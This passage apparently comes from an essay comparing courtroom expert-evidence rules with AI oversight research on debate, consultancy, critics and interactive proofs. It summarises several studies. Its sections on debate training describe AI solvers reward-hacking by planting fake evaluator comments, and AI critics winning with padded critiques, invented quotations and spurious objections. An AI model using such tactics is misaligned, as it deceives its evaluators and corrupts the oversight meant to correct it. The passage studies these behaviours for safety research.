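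The main change is that the party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. This is a compromise between commenters who wanted an expert in every case and those who thought good test results should be enough.

The committee's note lists what a judge should examine:

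- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the result
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

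The note advises judges to exclude a system's result in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A judge can still admit the result if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The committee thus accepts that measured accuracy can sometimes make up for a missing explanation.

The committee wanted to hear from technology experts before deciding whether any rule was needed, and met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opening panel, on deepfakes, and reports no decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules. The committee has agreed that if it revives Rule 707, it would have to publish the new draft for comment.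 On the usual timetable, a draft published in August 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

Ontario has been moving faster. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November 2026.

### What a witness adds to a printout

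Suppose a program compares two songs and its printout gives only a similarity score of 87%. A musicologist who used the program could tell the jury what the score means, whether two unrelated songs in the same style often score 80%, and whether the program was designed for this kind of music. The other side's lawyer could ask whether the musicologist tried any other program first.

The Daily Journal's *You can't cross-examine a machine* points out that cross-examination may expose a human expert's bias or commercial motive. A program may have the same bias because of its developer's choices, but the developer does not testify. The technician who testifies instead may be unable to answer any useful question about the program.

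The committee's note suggests some substitutes for cross-examination, though it still treats the lack of it as a concern. The opponent can bring in an expert to criticise the system, or show that it has given inconsistent answers. The judge can warn jurors not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it. The mock trials suggest that losing cross-examination may matter less than lawyers think, since questions about research methods often did not help jurors notice flaws. But a human expert's answers also help the judge and the opposing expert, who can use them better than jurors can.

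An AI explainer falls between the musicologist and the printout. It can answer questions, and an opponent could look for contradictions by asking it the same question in a hundred different wordings, which a human witness would not tolerate. But its answers about its own work are more output from the same system, so the evaluator would still need the log of what it ran. The redraft's questions about records and reproducibility would therefore matter even for a system that explains itself fluently.

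### Measured error rates as an entry test

An evaluator could require an AI explainer to pass a test of its error rate before hearing it on a new question. Error rate is the *Daubert* factor that judges understand least, but it is the one best suited to AI systems. Baldwin and colleagues could give each firearms examiner only 15 comparisons, but a developer can ask an AI explainer enough questions to estimate this rate for each field and type of question.

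How much a perfect score shows about a system's reliability depends on the number of questions. If a system answers 300 questions without a mistake, its true error rate on questions of that kind could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. After 30 questions without a mistake, the true rate could be almost 10%.

The main problem is that the questions in new research may differ from those in the test, and a larger test doesn't solve it. Suppose 90% of the test questions are routine and 10% are difficult, and the system gets 1% of the routine ones and 11% of the difficult ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 2%. If 80% of the questions in its new research are difficult, the rate rises to 9%, even though the system hasn't changed.

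This is likely because questions with known answers have already been settled, and settled questions are probably easier on average than open ones. The system may also have seen the answers in its training data, in which case the test partly measures memory. The Rule 707 draft covers this in general terms, under the question of whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". For a facial-recognition program, a court can check whether the test included photographs of similar quality and people of similar ages. It is much harder to say what would make a settled research question sufficiently similar to an open one.

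Developers can make the test more realistic by using results that other researchers obtained after the system's training ended and have not yet published. If the system misjudges 15 of 100 such findings, that 15% error rate is a better guide to its accuracy on new research than a 2% error rate on textbook problems. The test would still leave out questions that take people years to settle, and the developer would have to repeat it for each new version of the system. In mathematics, the evaluator can sometimes avoid the problem because a computer can check the proof itself.

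An entry test is therefore more useful for rejecting an AI explainer than for accepting one. If a system often gets settled questions wrong, the evaluator has good reason not to trust it on open ones. Passing the test makes the system's reports worth considering, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to believe them.

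## People judging two AI advocates or one AI adviser

Since 2023, researchers have tested how well people decide what to believe after hearing from either one adviser or two who disagree. The questions have known answers, as in the maths experiments.

### The experiment that set the pattern

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues mostly used people, because AI models in 2023 still argued too poorly to stand in for a system that knows more than its evaluator. The 19 participants, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and evaluators. The questions came from a reading test on science-fiction stories several thousand words long. For each question, only the debaters had read the story.

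Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and in consultancy the consultant defended one chosen at random. Debaters and consultants could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The evaluator could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round.

Evaluators were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates also took fewer rounds, an average of 2.7 compared with 4 for consultancies. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the evaluator 40% of the time, often by hiding the decisive passage. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's argument that competition works when parties can hide evidence but can't fake it.

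When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. Evaluators were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at defending wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, evaluators were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer but only 74% if it defended the right one, perhaps because its clumsy arguments for wrong answers contained specific falsehoods that evaluators could spot.

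Khan and colleagues found a clear difference with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, on the same kind of question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human evaluators were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. AI evaluators became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

The 2023 comparison was not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues added consultancy about four months after the debates began. The evaluators had more practice by then, which should have helped consultancy if anything. Individual skill also mattered a great deal, and the two best evaluators got all 36 of their debates right.

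### Claims about science, with no text to quote

Hiding a story from someone is an artificial way to make them a non-expert. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an experiment from October 2026 with 507 people recruited online, Carro and colleagues relied instead on gaps in what people already knew. The questions covered ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. One was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the United States paid for exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic travel was not viable.

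Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Afterwards, they chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
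| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The groups started ten percentage points apart. One likely reason is that 60% of the consultancy group began with a correct general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, compared with 51% of the debate group. A group that starts below 50% has more room to improve. The groups were also so small that chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores.

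The changes of mind are better evidence. Among people who began with the right answer, 4 of 38 abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 corrected themselves after a debate and 16 of 39 after a consultancy. The unequal start doesn't explain the result, because if those rates had applied to two groups that both started at 50% correct, the debate group would have finished at about 62% and the consultancy group at about 49%.

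The advantage of debate was that people who were already right mostly stayed right. Debate corrected mistaken people slightly less often than consultancy did, at 35% compared with 41%.

The final accuracy after debate was still low, at 57.6%. With 92 people, that is not clearly better than chance. To stop the debaters from drifting into agreement, Carro and colleagues required whoever defended a false statement to defend the false general belief too. This probably made the false side easier to catch, because a debater free to choose its own story could have told a subtler lie. In the supersonic debate, one copy pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other had to argue that nobody could ban something that didn't functionally exist.

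Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. After debate, confidence was a useful sign of accuracy. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. A developer could therefore accept only the confident decisions and send the rest to someone else.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their final accuracy was 58%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, which may be true but isn't established by this result.

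### Voting and discussion among evaluators

The largest gains came from combining several people's answers. After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With more weight given to confident voters, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

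Part of this 19-point gain comes from voting itself. If each of three people is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is about 43% when *p* is 0.45 and 65% when *p* is 0.60. Voting moves accuracy further from 50% in either direction, so it widens the gap between before and after.

Final accuracy is a fairer measure of what voting adds. In the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of individuals were right after reading a debate. From that figure, the formula predicts that a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues observed, and a majority of nine about 70%. But when the debater defending the false answer makes an unusually good case, most people who read that debate will make the same mistake, and adding voters will make the majority more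 likely to be wrong.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in online groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Eighty were right before the discussion and 79 after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance.

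Discussion did help Salerno and colleagues' mock jurors, especially when a lawyer had asked about specific flaws, but they had longer to talk than Carro and colleagues' groups. Carro and colleagues also chose topics that few people know well, so most of their groups probably had no well-informed member to learn from.

Discussion could even reduce accuracy when the evaluators were copies of one AI model. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief and others from a true one. When panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three, a lone copy with the right answer gave in more often (26% of the time) than a lone copy with the wrong answer (18%). Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models, with different invented backgrounds.

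### Evaluators who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject many feel strongly about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o acted as debater and consultant, and could cite sources.

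Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Sceptics and people with mainstream views each gained about seven points from debate, so strong opinions did not prevent it from working. Consultancy reduced accuracy only among people with mainstream views, by more than seven points. Sceptics improved by five points, perhaps because they were also more sceptical of the consultant. When the consultant wrongly disputed a correct answer, sceptics kept that answer 61% of the time and the others 40%.

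Rahman and colleagues also report separate results for consultants that defended the right answer and those that defended the wrong one. Readers can work out from these results how many evaluators agreed with the consultant before and after hearing it.

| Consultant's answer | Evaluators who agreed at the start | Evaluators who agreed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
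| Wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

The consultant gained 22 points of agreement when it was right and 23 when it was wrong. Evaluators showed some discernment, since a right consultant persuaded 75% of the people who had disagreed with it and a wrong one persuaded only 51%. But a wrong consultant started with more people to persuade, so it gained as much agreement overall. Mock jurors who hear a second expert often become sceptical of both, whereas these evaluators, who heard only one adviser, mostly believed it.

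By Rahman and colleagues' figures, about 60% of the evaluators whose consultant disagreed with them adopted its answer. That doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that such a consultant often provokes resistance.

People may believe an adviser too readily even when they can check its work. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that an AI model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

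In the main experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to check. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, about as often as if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

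The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and remember evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and a person who confirms two or three of them may trust the conclusion. Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answer. They averaged 73%, but two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer lowered the others' scores, but the possibility is worth testing. A developer could apply blinding to evaluators too, by asking them to research a question before they learn the AI system's conclusion.

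An earlier experiment in the same study let 192 people question a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Half first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model and 75% for the model alone. Overall, reading the arguments made no reliable difference. The arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

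### Why a consultant is not a neutral expert

A consultant in these experiments defends an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time, so it is not a neutral expert. The experiments therefore don't show that two partisan experts, as in the common-law system, beat one neutral expert, as in the continental system. The nearest equivalent to consultancy in court is a trial in which only one side, chosen by a coin toss, has hired an expert. In the asbestosis trial that Hans described, where the defence called nobody, the jury was in much the same position as an evaluator in a consultancy.

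Michael and colleagues chose this design for two reasons. First, developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and if people can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn only to sound right. Consultancy represents the worst case of that training. Second, making the consultant wrong half of the time gives both answers the same chance of being right, as in debate. These are good reasons, but the consultant still doesn't resemble a court-appointed expert, who at least tries to give the right answer.

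The difference could reverse the result. In Rahman and colleagues' data, evaluators were right 84% of the time with a right consultant and 37% with a wrong one. If evaluators reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right a fraction *x* of the time, their accuracy would be

0.84*x* + 0.37(1 − *x*).

At *x* = 0.5 this gives the observed 60%. At *x* = 0.9 it gives 79%, well above the 70% that evaluators reached after debate. An adviser would only need to be right about 70% of the time to match the debates. For the 2023 experiment with human debaters, a similar calculation gives a break-even point of about 86%, because evaluators were more accurate after those debates.

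This estimate is rough, since people might trust a reliable adviser more, and an adviser might argue better for an answer it had chosen itself. But it is close to what Recchia and colleagues found on quite different questions. For an adviser that is right 75% of the time, the formula gives 72%, and their evaluators scored between 69% and 74%.

The experiments therefore show that people do better when they hear both sides than when they hear one side picked at random. They do not address whether courts should appoint experts, and they cannot show that two opposed AI explainers are better than one that is trying to be accurate. Testing that would require open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any arrangement had beaten open consultancy with human evaluators and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues'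 consultant also argued for assigned answers, so their experiment did not make this comparison. With AI evaluators, Kenton and colleagues reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy, except when the AI explainer had chosen the wrong answer.

That exception is the best argument for continuing to test debate. The formula rewards an adviser for being right often, but advice does the most harm when a usually reliable adviser is wrong, because an evaluator who has learned to trust it has little reason to look further. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user typically reviews one model's answer, so most people are already in this situation.

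Comparisons of debate with consultancy are also hard to interpret because debate adds two things at once. The evaluator hears a case for each answer and hears each debater reply to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael separated the two in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by adding "double consultancy", in which the evaluator reads a case for each answer but neither advocate sees the other's case. Any advantage of debate over this arrangement must come from the replies. Carro and colleagues had no such group, so their evaluators may have benefited simply from reading a second opinion. Levett and Kovera's study raises the same doubt, because an opposing expert changed mock jurors' verdicts whether or not that expert addressed the research.

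### From a short question to a research result

An evaluator in Carro and colleagues' experiment read at most 600 words and then chose between two statements, one of which was true. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are structurally simple. The questions are hard because the evaluator doesn't know the facts, and they don't require following a long chain of reasoning. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without asking specialists to check them.

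In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says people will need AI's help to check work such as a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. The positive results he describes come mainly from the reading test, and he says researchers at DeepMind found no positive results on harder subjects without a hidden text.

A question about a story is easier to settle than a research result because a few sentences are often enough to answer it. In the 2023 debates, the evaluator saw only 3.5% of the story on average. A claim that a drug reduces hospital admissions may rest on thousands of patient records, none of which proves it alone. Michael and colleagues themselves doubt that debaters could always explain a pattern learned from many examples by pointing to a few of them.

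A research result may also be partly right, or right for the wrong reasons. If one AI explainer says that the drug cuts admissions by 20% and the other says it has no effect, the true effect may be a 5% cut, but the evaluator would still have to declare a winner. In new research, unlike in two-answer questions, there is no guarantee that one side deserves to win.

Mistakes can also be hard to locate in long arguments. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates about tricky physics problems in which the dishonest debater gave an argument with many steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step contained the mistake. The honest debater could only say that there was an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a long argument that was correct. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant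 problem in their debates about stories. It is more likely with a research paper, where a conclusion can depend on hundreds of choices about data and method.

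## Whether an AI explainer can be made neutral

A single adviser who is right often enough can serve an evaluator better than two opposed advocates, so the obvious alternative to debate is an AI explainer that takes no side. Continental courts appoint human experts who are likewise meant to take no side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues considered an AI version of the neutral magistrate in inquisitorial procedure, but objected that developers would have to reward it directly for seeking the truth, which is "precisely the problem we are trying to solve".

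Developers who don't know the right answers can only reward a system for answers an evaluator accepts, which may teach it merely to sound right. A court that appoints a toxicologist doesn't have this problem, because it didn't train the toxicologist by rewarding opinions it liked.

Developers can instead train a system on questions with known answers and hope that it stays accurate on the rest. That may work quite well, but for new research they have no known answers to check it against. In debate, developers reward a system for winning the argument rather than for telling the truth, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend.

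### Which faults of litigation would remain

Michael and colleagues list five criticisms legal scholars make of adversarial litigation. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to two copies of one AI model.

| Criticism of litigation | Two copies of one AI model |
|---|---|
| The more skilful advocate has an advantage | The copies have equal skill |
| American prosecutors have more money than defendants, and help from police and forensic laboratories | A developer can give both copies the same files and computing time |
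| Lawyers keep evidence secret to surprise the other side | Shared files prevent most of this |
| Trials cost so much that people accept plea bargains against their own interests | Long debates are cheap |
| Advocates distort the facts | The problem remains |

They expected that using identical models would solve the problems of unequal skill and unequal access to information, and that automation would make long debates practical. They thought it was still an open question whether an evaluator who hears two distorted accounts will arrive at the truth, although the judges in their experiments usually did. Equal skill doesn't guarantee this, because one side may have a harder task. The true answer might take twenty steps to explain, while the false one needs only a plausible sentence.

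### When the adviser chooses its own answer

The case for a neutral adviser is that a capable and honest model, left to choose its own answer, usually chooses the right one. Kenton and colleagues measured this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text it could read, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images. By the estimate from Rahman and colleagues' data, a single adviser would match a debate if it chose correctly roughly 70% of the time, and all three figures are at or above that level.

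The evaluators were all AI models, most of them weaker than the adviser. In open consultancy, they were about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Rejecting answers this way is a mild form of the blanket scepticism discussed earlier, and the evaluator gains nothing from it. If the adviser is right 84% of the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right, the evaluator will be right 77% of the time. It would have been right 84% of the time if it had accepted every answer.

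The study also tested open debate, in which one copy of the model argues for the answer it would choose and a second copy has to argue for the other. Evaluators then rejected the first copy's wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out for the best evaluator on questions without a text, but open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall on questions about a text.

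Evaluators probably accept an adviser's errors for several reasons. One is that nobody contradicts the adviser. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so a weaker evaluator knows little that would help it check the answer. The adviser may also argue unusually well for its mistakes because it believes them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. The paper takes this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That is a reasonable interpretation, but a model that was sincerely mistaken would have the same advantage.

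In the 2024 experiments, the researchers assigned the adviser an answer rather than letting it choose. They simulated a choice by keeping only the sessions where the assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. A model trained to persuade might instead choose whichever answer was easier to argue for.

### Why a high score can mean no oversight

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine an extreme version of the free-choosing adviser, a scheme called OpenTrust in which the adviser picks an answer and the evaluator always believes it. Because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would beat any arrangement that relied on a weak evaluator's judgement. Yet it involves no oversight, so the evaluator would still believe the adviser if it began to lie.

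They therefore propose to measure how much an adviser gains by telling the truth. If *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability the evaluator gives the true answer after hearing an adviser argue for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability given to the false answer after hearing an adviser argue for that, the measure is

log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>.

Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the measure is zero.

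The same comparison changes how to read Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, in which the evaluators were people. A consultant ended with 84% of evaluators on its side when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference of 21 percentage points. After a debate, about 70% sided with the right answer and 30% with the wrong one, a difference of 40 points. A developer who wanted good answers from an already honest model might prefer the single adviser, but one who wanted to use evaluators' decisions to make a model honest should prefer the debate, because being right increases support almost twice as much there.

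Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also ran a small test with 100 school maths problems and GPT-4o mini as the evaluator. Debate gave truthful advisers the largest advantage. Consultancy gave them a smaller advantage than having the evaluator score them against its own prior opinion, apparently because a consultant could persuade this evaluator by conversing with it.

### A solver and a critic in training

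Until recently, most experiments used models already trained for other purposes and only instructed them to debate. The 2018 proposal was mainly to use debate to train the debaters, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) rewards a model according to another AI model's verdicts. Reward hacking is earning the reward by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes instead of doing the task.

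The Google DeepMind team used competition-style maths problems with known answers. A model of roughly the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued against it. The evaluator was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that received no further training and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. No people judged the solutions.

The evaluator read each solution and critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run where they rewarded the solver for matching them.

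| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Evaluator, no critic | 72.6% |
| Evaluator, after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| The known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the evaluator's verdicts and the true answers. A difference of two points is modest. The paper estimates a 99.9% chance that debate was better, but this overstates the certainty because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, as the researchers acknowledge.

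The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to put fake comments from the evaluator or a critic into its solutions, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The evaluator's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

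But the critic could exploit the evaluator too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the evaluator favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the excess. They think such exploitation is probably the default result of this kind of training. Even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

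The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the evaluator by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict. It learned to invent quotations from the solution and claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply offset some of the damage. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They suspect the problems in that experiment were too easy for its models, though nobody has tested that explanation.

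### The honest broker

The researchers came close to testing neutrality directly by giving the critic two sets of instructions. In the "Honest Broker" version, they told the critic that its "primary duty is to the truth" and that it should explain the one decisive mistake if the solution was wrong, or confirm the solution if it was right. In the "Incentive-Aligned" version, they told it to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it could find no mistake, it was to point to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct.

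By the end of training, the instructions made no difference. Both critics attacked nearly everything, sometimes by finding steps the solver had skipped and sometimes by quibbling over whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right, but they rarely did so later. The evidence is a description of the critics' behaviour, and only one of the four debate runs used the second set of instructions, but the reward makes the finding plausible. A critic that confirms a correct solution helps the solver win and receives almost no reward, so training discourages what the honest broker is supposed to do.

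Expert witnesses in England sign a similar declaration, but nobody retrains them thousands of times based on whether their client won. If an AI explainer is trained that way and the reward favours one side, a written duty to be neutral will probably have very little effect.

The reward also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. Training brought the solver's accuracy back to about the usual peak, because solving the problems was the easier way to win. A developer's choice of reward seems to matter much more than its instructions, whether those instructions are good or bad.

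They also used the known answers to reward the critic for the truth. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for bringing the evaluator to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the evaluator was too erratic or too stubborn. These results support Michael and colleagues, since the neutral critics needed an answer key. But they also mean that an answer key isn't enough, because a neutral expert who knows the truth must still convince a listener who knows less.

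It is unclear how far any of this applies to human evaluators. People may be less swayed by length than AI evaluators are, or more swayed by confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found the difference its title describes, so AI evaluators are a doubtful substitute for people here.

### A critic with no side to defend

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic was free to support or oppose it. The paper describes this critic as "closer to a verifier than an advocate". It resembles a neutral expert whom a judge asks to review a party's expert report. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, where the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The evaluators were again weaker AI models, and nobody trained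 any of the models for the task.

In three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weak evaluator, the critic raised the evaluator's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the evaluator stopped approving wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two. The score measured how well evaluators recognised both right and wrong solutions, so approving everything would earn a poor score.

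The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the evaluator at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the evaluator checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. In one failed pairing, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the evaluator had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The evaluator behaved like the mock jurors who reacted to the presence of an opposing expert but paid little attention to the criticism. The researchers say five pairings are too few to establish the rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

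The first critique produced all of the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not close the gap either. The evaluator benefited from a separate check of the proposed answer and apparently did not need the rest of the debate.

This is the best evidence so far for a neutral AI explainer, but it depends on a model that was already fairly honest and good at checking. Nobody rewarded this critic for winning. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that weren't trained alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. An untrained critic may stay neutral, but the solver can keep learning to evade it.

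### Questioning one model without trusting it

In 2026 several computer scientists took a different approach, questioning a single model in a way that doesn't rely on its honesty. They borrowed the idea of an interactive proof, in which a powerful "prover" makes a claim and a weak "verifier" asks questions until it can accept or reject the claim. In a good protocol, the verifier nearly always accepts true claims from an honest prover and seldom accepts false ones, however the prover behaves.

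*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposes protocols that, unlike debate, do not assume that both models are equally able or that one of them is truthful. One of its main results covers only "robust" computations, whose outcome stays the same even if a small share of the judgements in them are wrong. No such protocol can work for every computation that relies on outside judgements, because if one wrong judgement can change the outcome, the verifier has to check them all.

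Suppose an AI explainer sorts 10,000 patient records and concludes that a drug reduces hospital admissions, and this conclusion would hold even if the explainer had sorted up to 5% of the records wrongly. If the conclusion is false, the explainer must have sorted more than 500 records wrongly. An evaluator who checks 60 records at random then has a chance of less than 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%, of missing every mistake. This holds whether the explainer is neutral, partisan or malicious, as long as it can't change its answers after learning which records the evaluator picked.

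Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, deal with that last condition by erasing the model's memory of each question before asking the next, which no court can do to a witness. Whoever runs the model saves its state once it has done the work and restores that state before each new question, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. In a small experiment with a program that recognises handwritten digits, the verifier needed about 76 checks for computations that used the program as many as 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the rewinding doesn't erase.

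These protocols assume that the verifier performs every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a person who makes mistakes, and points out that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the explainer in the drug example had misfiled a harmless 1% of the records, 60 checks would find at least one mistake 45% of the time, so an evaluator who rejected the work at the first mistake would often reject a true conclusion.

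The paper's example is a conference organiser checking that a schedule has no conflicts. This claim is not robust, since one conflict makes it false. If there are 200 requirements and one conflict, the organiser must check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. The simulations used an AI model as the organiser and had mixed results, so nobody yet knows how well people would manage.

Many research claims are more like the schedule than the patient records. One wrong assumption about which patients to include can overturn a conclusion, and checking individual records won't reveal it. Random checks are most useful for the large, repetitive parts of research, which are also what an evaluator has least time to read.

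### Correct answers with a slant

An AI explainer can also give the right answer and still not be neutral. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that there are usually many ways to argue for a true conclusion. A debater can choose which facts to mention, in what order and with what emphasis, and can make those choices to serve another purpose. An explainer might correctly report that a class of drugs works while drawing all its examples from one manufacturer.

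They analyse a form of debate in which one model reports a long series of probabilities and the other may challenge any that are inaccurate. Small deviations can't be challenged successfully, but the information they convey adds up over the rounds. As a partial remedy, they have the opponent look for deviations that persist in one direction over several rounds, which makes more work for the evaluator. The analysis is mathematical, and they did not test whether real models deviate in this way. Their concern is a more precise version of the old worry that a court-appointed expert may favour one school of thought.

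### Blind spots that both sides share

If the solver and the critic are copies of the same model, they share its misconceptions. This matters most when the critic is free to agree with the solver, because it will then approve any mistake it would also have made, and the evaluator will hear no objection.

Assigning sides gives some protection. In the 2024 open debates, the second debater was a copy of a model that would have chosen the wrong answer, yet evaluators caught many more of the mistakes once it had to argue the other side. But those questions had only two answers, so assigning the second debater the other side in effect gave it the right one. In new research, a critic who is told to disagree doesn't know the correct alternative.

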